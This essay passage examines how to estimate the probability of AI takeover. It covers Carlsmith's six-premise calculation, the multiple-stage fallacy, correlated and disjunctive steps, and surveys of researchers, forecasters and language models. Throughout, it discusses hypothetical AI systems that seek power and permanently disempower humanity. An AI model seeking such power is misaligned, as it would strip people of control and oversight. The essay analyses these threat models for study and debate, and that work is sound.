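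The principle doesn't change what anyone should believe. The juror is still 80% confident of guilt after he acquits, and the doctor's credence is still 5% while she waits for the results. An advocate who says the stakes are too high to demand proof may be right about precautions, but he hasn't given the sceptic a reason to think takeover more likely. A sceptic makes an equally bad mistake if he goes from "nobody has proved that AI will take over" to a credence near zero. Alexander recalls the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. No one had yet done the studies, so the lack of evidence gave them little reason to think it didn't.

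Anyone who wants to change another person's beliefs has to supply the reasons. Raising a sceptic's probability of AI takeover from 0.1% to 5% means raising her odds from 1:999 to 1:19, or about fiftyfold. Telling her that she might be wrong will seldom be enough. The advocate has to show her that takeover would be a serious possibility if she were wrong.

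## Can a number be reached by multiplying the steps of the argument?

An advocate who wants to show that takeover is a serious possibility can set out the argument step by step and ask the sceptic how likely she finds each step. Multiplying her answers gives her credence in the conclusion. This method, which forecasters call decomposition, is attractive because the steps may be easier to judge than the whole. Although nobody has seen an AI takeover, for example, companies are known to have released products that they didn't fully understand.

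For three steps *A*, *B* and *C*, the rule is

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

Suppose a restaurant kitchen has a 2% chance of catching fire each year, the sprinklers then have a 10% chance of failing, and the fire has a 50% chance of destroying the building if the sprinklers fail. The yearly chance of losing the building this way is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.1%. The 10% must be the failure rate during a fire, because sprinklers that work in 99% of routine tests may do much worse when a fire has cut the power to their pump.

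### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans to achieve objectives and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

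| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
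| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's first five premises together describe a takeover, so his probability for takeover itself was 5.4%. The sixth premise is a judgement about how bad a takeover would be.

The two 40% figures lower the total most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually encounters, and he thought testing would expose many failures. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas. That is far less severe than humans losing all control, and people might recover from it.

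He treated the 5% result as a rough estimate. His central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and entering low or high values for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also thought 5% was slightly too low, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

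In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%. The note included no new figures for the premises, but he explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Dividing his original 5% by the 65% he gave the first premise gives about 8%, the chance of catastrophe his estimates implied he would assign if APS systems arrived. When he imagined facing billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

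A sceptic may object that imagined fear is poor evidence about AI. Carlsmith considers someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now just because she will be frightened later. He trusts his own future judgement more, since by then he will have seen the machines. But in 2021 he could only guess what he would think when he saw them. He did learn from the division that two of his beliefs were inconsistent, but not which one to change. He could have decided that his fear was excessive.

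### Two lower estimates

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In a reply, the blogger Matthew Adelstein listed five things that could prevent this, and estimated the chance that each would fail if the others had failed too:

- There is a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents.
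- There is a 30% chance that ordinary training methods don't make them safe enough.
- There is a 30% chance that better methods don't work either.
- There is a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss.
- There is an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

The product, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, is about 2.6%. Adelstein's event is close to takeover because it includes disempowerment as well as death, but he gives no deadline. He puts the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%.

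The third figure is the hardest to judge. If ordinary training had failed to make superintelligence safe, that would suggest the problem was harder than Adelstein expected, and better methods might be less likely to work. Raising the chance that they fail from 30% to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%. Adelstein may already have allowed for this, but a reader who borrows his figures should check that she has too.

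Richard Hanania, a political commentator, used a similar method in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. He listed eight views, any one of which would mean that AI won't wipe out humanity, and gave each a probability that he says he made up:

| View | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns | 25% |
| Alignment turns out to be easy | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
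| AI is naturally benevolent | 10% |
| AI finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% |
| AI systems keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
| The whole idea of general intelligence is mistaken | 35% |

The advocates are right only if all eight views are false. Multiplying the probabilities that each view is false gives 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90³ × 0.65², or about 12%.

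Hanania then multiplies the 12% by 0.6 twice, because he gives a 40% chance that the problem has no solution and a 40% chance that politics would prevent people from using one. The result, about 4%, is the probability both that AI will destroy humanity unless people act and that they can prevent it. If he became convinced that nothing could be done, the 4% would fall to zero while the danger stayed at 12%. The 12% is therefore the figure to compare with Carlsmith's or Adelstein's, though it is for extinction.

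Even the 12% assumes that the eight views are independent, and Hanania admits that some of them overlap. The third looks like a special case of the second, and the first is close to the eighth. Removing the first and third raises the result to about 22%. He replies that arguments are easier to split than to merge, so a longer list would make the case for doom look weaker. But splitting a view shouldn't change its total probability. If alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, listing ten ways it could be easy doesn't change that 30%.

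### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities this way at all. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he discusses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and given him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

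By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. That gap is better evidence against the method than Trump's success alone, since a candidate with a 2% chance will sometimes succeed, and Yudkowsky allows that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver's estimate of 50% for each later stage didn't account for that.

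Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that people make with such lists. They use the probability of each stage as it looks today, without assuming that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages.

Soares applied the third criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. Soares's own probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 69%. His probabilities for a shorter version with three premises multiplied to 77%, which he still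 thought was too low.

Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version himself, as an appendix to his report. He gave its premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, the same as in the longer version. If having more steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have produced a higher one. However, he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his estimate.

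The multiplication rule is correct, and the three mistakes Yudkowsky describes are all in the choice of steps or the numbers assigned to them. Some readers of his post therefore disliked the word "fallacy", which lets people dismiss a calculation without finding anything wrong with it. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used decomposition all the time. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) also discusses a basic error that people are thought to make in the other direction, which is failing to multiply along a chain of independent events and so judging the whole chain likelier than it is.

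A low product may also be correct. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, objects that people are too quick to blame the method when a calculation like Carlsmith's gives a low answer. Perhaps takeover does require several separate things to happen. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. A forecaster ought to split that prediction into parts, because a single overall guess would hide how much has to happen.

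### When one step makes the next more likely

Suppose takeover requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that each step has a 90% chance if it is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world she lives in should still give each step 50%, the average of the two. But the chance of all five steps is now 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%, which is nearly ten times what it was before.

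Conditional probabilities remove the discrepancy. Once the first step has happened, the world is 90% likely to be a careless one, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. Each further step that happens makes a careless world more likely.

| Step | Probability on its own | Running product if independent | Probability given the earlier steps | True running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
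| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 89% | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 6% | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 3% | 90% | 30% |

People find it hard to supply the numbers in the fourth column. To get the last one right, a sceptic has to imagine that four things she doubted have happened and work out how much they would have changed her mind. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. High figures such as 90% can also sound arrogant, especially to readers who have learned that people are usually overconfident.

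In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith proposes making the common cause a separate premise. In the example, a person would first estimate the chance that the world is careless (50%) and then the chance that all five steps hold if it is (59%). Multiplying the two gives about 30% and leaves out only the tiny chance of takeover in a careful world.

The common cause is less clear with real AI. Soares suggests humanity's general competence. He cites Covid-19, which he considers a ten-trillion-dollar warning that governments failed to act on. Carlsmith agrees that competence could link some of the steps, but he sees no obvious connection between how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to align. The best link he can find is the reliability of the people making the predictions. If Yudkowsky's first few predictions come true, it makes sense to trust him more about the rest.

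An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into banning the systems that caused it, which is one reason Carlsmith gave his fifth premise only 40%. Soares doubts that people would learn from such a disaster. He also doubts that they would get the chance, since he thinks few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Liam Robins, a blogger who has published his own step-by-step estimate, became more optimistic because a year of alarming but limited incidents had attracted attention from companies and officials. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he raised the chance that people would identify and stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%.

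Even skilled forecasters can give probabilities for the steps of an argument that don't multiply to their estimate for its conclusion. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reports that Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put his six premises to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. Their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate for the same catastrophe was 1%. Some of this gap may come from the arithmetic, because multiplying a group's median answers needn't give the median of its members' products. Still, a sceptic who quotes the 0.2% is quoting a number that the group didn't give. In separate answers about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), the superforecasters gave a 6% chance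 of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070.

### Ways to be safe and ways to fail

Adelstein and Hanania both list things that could keep humanity safe, and assume that any one of them would be enough. With five such safeguards, each independent and 50% likely to work, the chance that all of them fail is about 3%. An advocate can instead list five things that humanity needs in order to survive. If each is independent and 50% likely, the chance of survival is about 3% and the chance of disaster about 97%. The individual probabilities are the same in both lists, so the difference comes entirely from assuming that all five must succeed rather than just one.

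One of Hanania's readers objected in a comment that there are also many ways AI could kill everyone, and that it would take only one of them, so the same method could show that humanity is almost certainly doomed.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argues that ruin is disjunctive, meaning that it can come about in any of several ways. He says survival requires AI developers to have enough time to make their systems safe, tell real solutions from fake ones, and keep dangerous technology from leaking. Researchers must also foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. He concludes that ruin within our lifetimes is more than 90% likely.

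He admits that the requirements are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, so its chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He says that however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, so he still puts the probability that humanity doesn't survive above 90%. His conclusion therefore depends much more on this judgement than on the number of problems he lists.

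Titotal, who invented the humble cosmologist, commented that Soares's list also leaves out a step, because it assumes without saying so that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Adelstein gives that step 80%, while Carlsmith gives 40% to a similar step, from a trillion dollars of damage to complete disempowerment. If humanity could survive a company releasing a misaligned system, not every item on the list is necessary for survival.

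A shorter example that Soares gave Carlsmith shows how much this matters. To survive, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. Someone could give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. (The numbers illustrate the format and aren't Soares's own.) Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, since a less competent community could still solve an easy problem, for example. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and 30% likely otherwise, the overall chance rises to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%.

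The same check works on a list of safeguards. For each one, the sceptic should consider whether it would prevent takeover if all the others had failed. Hanania's sixth view is that AI systems would keep one another in check, but this might not help if they all had goals that conflicted with humanity's. He acknowledges that such a balance would create dangers for people as well as opportunities.

The forecaster Eli Lifland raises a related worry in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that Carlsmith's premises treat the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when it may be more natural to think of it as reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks the first framing can push estimates too low. Under that framing, getting to 2070 without a takeover would count as success, even if the danger were still growing.

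Advocates can misuse lists too, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns in its title. Suppose there are four routes to takeover, each with a 10% chance. If no two can happen together, the chance of takeover is 40%. If they are independent, it is 34%. If all four happen in exactly the same circumstances, it is 10%. An advocate who keeps adding routes without asking how far they overlap makes Hanania's mistake in reverse.

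Having several ways to complete one step is also different from having several complete routes to takeover. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for AI to quickly outperform humans at science and engineering. If so, a sceptic should give that step a high probability, but the other steps, including whether such an AI would want to take over, would still need their own probabilities.

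The format doesn't determine the answer. Robins used a list of eleven claims, compiled by the podcaster Liron Shapira, that could each give someone a reason not to expect doom. Such a list should favour low estimates, but he got 42.22% because he found most of the claims implausible. He then reduced this to 17.42% by giving a 60% weight to the much lower figure from superforecasters. A year earlier, his steps had given 37.5%, but he had applied other corrections that cut this more than tenfold, and published a figure of about 3%. His view of the steps had therefore changed little, and he says most of the rise in his published number came from dropping or weakening those corrections.

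### Should uncertain steps give a mean or a median?

So far each step has had a single probability, but people are often unsure what that probability should be. Alex Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that accounting for this uncertainty leads to a much lower estimate. He entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, for arguments that would change the fund's views on AI.

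Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, about steps similar to Carlsmith's. Their answers varied enormously. Simple summaries of the survey put the risk of catastrophe at around 10% to 50%. When Bates used the whole spread of answers for each step, his best estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. He borrowed the technique from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. It gives low results more often than high ones because one very unlikely step makes the whole product small, even if every other step is likely.

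A simpler case shows what happens. Suppose that takeover needs two independent steps, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. There are four equally likely combinations:

| First step | Second step | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

The median, or middle value, is just under 1%, while the mean, or ordinary average, is 25%. Bates would be right to say that this world is probably low-risk, since the danger is below 1% in three of the four cases. He calls means misleading because, as here, they may not describe any of the cases.

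But a person making a single decision needs the mean. Suppose she must drive one of four identical-looking cars, three with good brakes and one whose brakes are almost certain to fail. The typical car is safe, but her chance of brake failure is about 25%. Similarly, a ticket that pays £100 if both steps happen is worth £25 to her. If she used the median and sold it for £1, she would lose £24 on average. Her credence in takeover is therefore the mean, the same kind of average that gave titotal's cosmologist his 1 in 230.

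The 25%, like the cosmologist's figure, comes mainly from the most dangerous case, so it depends on giving that case a one-in-four chance. Bates's spread comes partly from disagreement between people, and how to combine their estimates is a separate problem.

Dependence affects the mean as well. If the two steps share a cause, so that both probabilities are 1% or both are 99%, the mean rises from 25% to 49%. Someone who averages each step separately and then multiplies will still get 25%.

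The median does matter to a person who can find out more before deciding. If a mechanic could inspect the brakes, the driver would learn that she was almost certainly safe or almost certainly in danger, and either answer would be more useful than 25%. Bates therefore wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. He suggests starting with whether people could stop an AI that had already acquired substantial resources, a step about which the experts in his survey were much more pessimistic than everyone else.

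## How far should a sceptic defer to the numbers other people give?

Bates's respondents gave such different probabilities for the same steps that many of them must have been far from the truth. Thousands of people have also estimated the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, and most of their estimates are higher than that of a sceptic with a low credence. Many of these people know more about AI than she does, so an advocate can skip the individual steps and ask why she trusts her own judgement over theirs.

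### What researchers, forecasters and AI models have answered

One source of the familiar 5% is a survey of AI researchers. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

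Grace and colleagues randomly gave other respondents different wordings. Among the 655 asked about only the next hundred years, the median was again 5%. Another 661 estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. This question comes closest to AI takeover, and its median was 10%. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The higher median must come from the wording or from chance differences between the groups, and an advocate would be unwise to base an argument on the gap between 5% and 10%.

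AI experts gave a similar figure in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. It offered them money for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

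The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the samples were small. Grace and colleagues, who also report these results, give 95% confidence intervals of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. Another sample of AI experts might easily have had a median below 1%.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a disaster directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of such a disaster by 2100 in two scenarios. It was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and 10% if AI progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A sceptic who quotes the 2% is therefore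 also assuming that AI will progress slowly and remain an assistant.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). On 10 September the dashboard's median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe on the same scale by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a gap about as wide as the one between the panel's two worlds.

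On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey question, word for word, to a much larger set of language models from 33 developers, and analysed the answers of 241. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | none | 5% |
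| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026, with no assumption about progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | death of a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | death of a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 (Kauk) | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | none | 10% |

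No row gives the probability of AI takeover, which could happen without killing anyone, and some expert figures are even less closely related to takeover. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic in that study.

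The form in which people answer can affect their estimates even more than the event they are asked about. The tournament's organisers also surveyed college graduates. They showed some of them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in percentages. If researchers are equally suggestible, their 5% could be a result of being asked for a percentage.

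Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that answers of 5% probably aren't much smaller probabilities rounded up. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many researchers also gave answers well above 10%, which can't all be clumsy attempts at a tiny number. This is a good argument that 5% isn't a rounding error, but a weaker one against the idea that people choose a number that sounds small, as 5 does in percentages. In the comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters. Another commenter replied that even an effect much smaller than a millionfold one would transform those groups' estimates.

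### Why 241 models don't amount to 241 opinions

The closest agreement in the table is among Kauk's language models, but their many matching answers are weaker evidence than an advocate might think. They would count for a lot if each model had reached its answer separately.

Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients with a certain cough. Two doctors run different tests on one of these patients, and each concludes from her own test that he has a 10% chance of having the disease. Each test has raised the odds elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. If the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, someone who knows both results should multiply the original odds by eleven twice, which gives 121:99, or a probability of 55%. If both doctors read the same test result, the probability is still 10%, and the second doctor's agreement adds only some reassurance that the first read the result correctly.

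Intermediate cases have a formula. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them removes as much error as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For 241 models with a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes to two. Nobody knows the real correlation, and the closeness of the answers doesn't help to find it, because a mistake that all the models share leaves no trace in the differences between them.

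A high correlation between models is likely because developers train them on much the same text, including articles that report the 2023 survey, and then adjust them by similar methods. In Kauk's data, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. The researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much as the models' did.

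According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each of the four models behind the institute's dashboard runs its own web searches, reads sources and submits a short rationale with its probabilities. But they search the same web, where they can find the survey, the panel's forecasts and one another's published numbers. They can also pick up other people's mistakes, such as the misreading of Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, which the institute's launch post repeats.

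Still, the models' answers may reflect more than the human estimates in their training data. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher numbers. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. An advocate could take this as a sign that better reasoning leads to more worry. A sceptic could answer that larger models have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, much of it written by worried people. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes. Until someone does so, the 10% adds little to the earlier human figures.

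### When people who seem equally reliable disagree

A sceptic can't easily dismiss the numbers human experts give. Philosophers have argued since the 2000s about how to respond to disagreement with an epistemic peer, roughly someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are. David Christensen's 2007 paper *Epistemology of Disagreement* describes two friends who work out in their heads what each diner owes for a restaurant meal. They have done this many times and are equally reliable, but one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. Philosophers call views of this kind conciliatory.

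Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), turned the idea into a rule. Before hearing her friend's answer, a person should consider how likely she would be to be right if the two of them disagreed. If she would have put her chances at even, she can't raise them after learning that they disagree merely because her own answer still looks correct to her, since her friend's answer looks correct to him too.

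Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast view. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and one peer reasons well and arrives at 20% while the other reasons badly and arrives at 80%. A strict equal-weight rule requires both to move to 50%. Kelly finds it odd that the quality of their reasoning should then make no difference to what they ought to believe, since they still have the evidence they started with. In his later work he allows that a peer's opinion is some evidence, to be weighed with everything else. He also accepts that when many people reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement can swamp one person's reading of the evidence.

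Kelly is right that the original evidence still counts, but his view is hard to apply when you are one of the people disagreeing, because the advocate and the sceptic each believe that they are the one who has reasoned well. If the only advice they get is to keep their probability if they reasoned well, neither will change it, and at least one of them will be making a mistake.

The rival advice is also hard to use because nobody has a record at forecasting AI takeovers, whereas the friends in the restaurant know each other's record at arithmetic. Elga considered a messier dispute like this, between two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion and many connected moral and factual questions. Setting abortion aside, each already thinks the other is wrong about most of those questions, so neither regards the other as a peer on the subject. Elga's rule therefore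 doesn't require them to adopt a view midway between their own.

A typical sceptic and a typical advocate disagree about takeover, but also about whether language models understand anything, whether training gives systems goals of their own, and how quickly governments would react to a warning. If the sceptic thinks the advocate is wrong about those three questions, she has a reason to expect him to be wrong about takeover too.

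But this reasoning is too permissive, because a member of any close-knit group could use it to dismiss every outsider, since outsiders disagree with the group about many things. Christensen insists that a person's reasons for discounting a peer must be independent of the reasoning in dispute. Whether AI systems will have goals of their own is a large part of the dispute about takeover, so the sceptic can't use her view of it to discount the advocate's judgment. She needs independent evidence, such as how well each of them answered questions that events have since settled. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on such questions, so neither camp can easily claim to be the better judge of the near future.

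In another version of Christensen's restaurant case, the friend announces that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner can reasonably stick to $43, because both friends will agree that a share can't exceed the total on the bill, and that check doesn't depend on anyone's mental arithmetic. Many sceptics react to talk of AI takeover as if someone had said $450, but a sceptic who merely finds takeover absurd has no comparable check to offer.

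Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion in the tournament, neither camp had materially moved the other. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

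Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that if such able people learned that others disagreed and still wouldn't change their estimates, an outsider who defers to them could refuse to change too. The joke points to a real difficulty for anyone who wants to defer to experts, because the experts disagree about how much they should defer to one another. But if Karger and colleagues are right about why nobody changed their estimates, the refusal was a failing, and outsiders have no reason to copy it.

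### How people come to be in each group

Before deferring to a consensus among AI safety specialists, a sceptic should know how people came to join the field. Suppose 1,000 people first look at the arguments for AI takeover, and 100 find them convincing while 900 find them silly. Fifty of the convinced go on to work in AI safety, and so do ten of the others, perhaps because they like the mathematics. Five-sixths of the field is then convinced, even though nine-tenths of the people who looked at the arguments weren't. A survey of the field would find a strong consensus that existed before any of its members had learned anything as specialists.

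*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard, who answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap between the audience's and the researchers' estimates partly to the kind of person who chooses to attend, and partly to a change in the wording and the two years of AI progress in between.

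The 2023 survey is much less exposed to this problem. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that the median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had thought about these effects only "a little" or "very little".

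Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, however. If those inclined to say 5% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest, a group that made up half of the respondents would be only a third of those invited, and the true median would be below 5%. Grace thinks a bias of this size is very unlikely, given how little people knew about the survey when they opened it. The differences she could measure didn't all bias the result upwards, since researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often and gave higher estimates.

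The finding about people who had thought little about AI risk can also weaken the advocate's case. It shows that campaigners didn't produce the 5%, but also that researchers can arrive at it without knowing anything about the arguments. If someone who can't remember considering the matter gives the same number as someone with views of his own, the number may be what a clever person says when he has no idea and wants to sound neither alarmed nor complacent. Grace and colleagues did find that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave more weight to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

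Selection can lower the numbers as well. People who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone have a strong reason not to spend their careers building it, so those who publish at AI conferences may be less worried than other equally knowledgeable people. Their careers and reputations also depend on AI being worthwhile. Some leave over their worries, as Coxon did, and may then no longer appear in surveys of people who publish.

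About 42% of the tournament's experts had also attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A commenter under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered plagues and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI wouldn't obviously make someone more afraid of nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may come from different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

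Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earn the title on questions that resolve within about two years, and most dramatic things don't happen in that time. A person who habitually bets on the status quo can therefore do very well on such questions and still be badly placed to judge something that would happen only once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found that both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters.

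But superforecasters do take some dangers from AI seriously. On the 2026 panel they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. They seem to doubt that such a disaster would lead to the end of humanity, a step that also lowered Carlsmith's estimate considerably.

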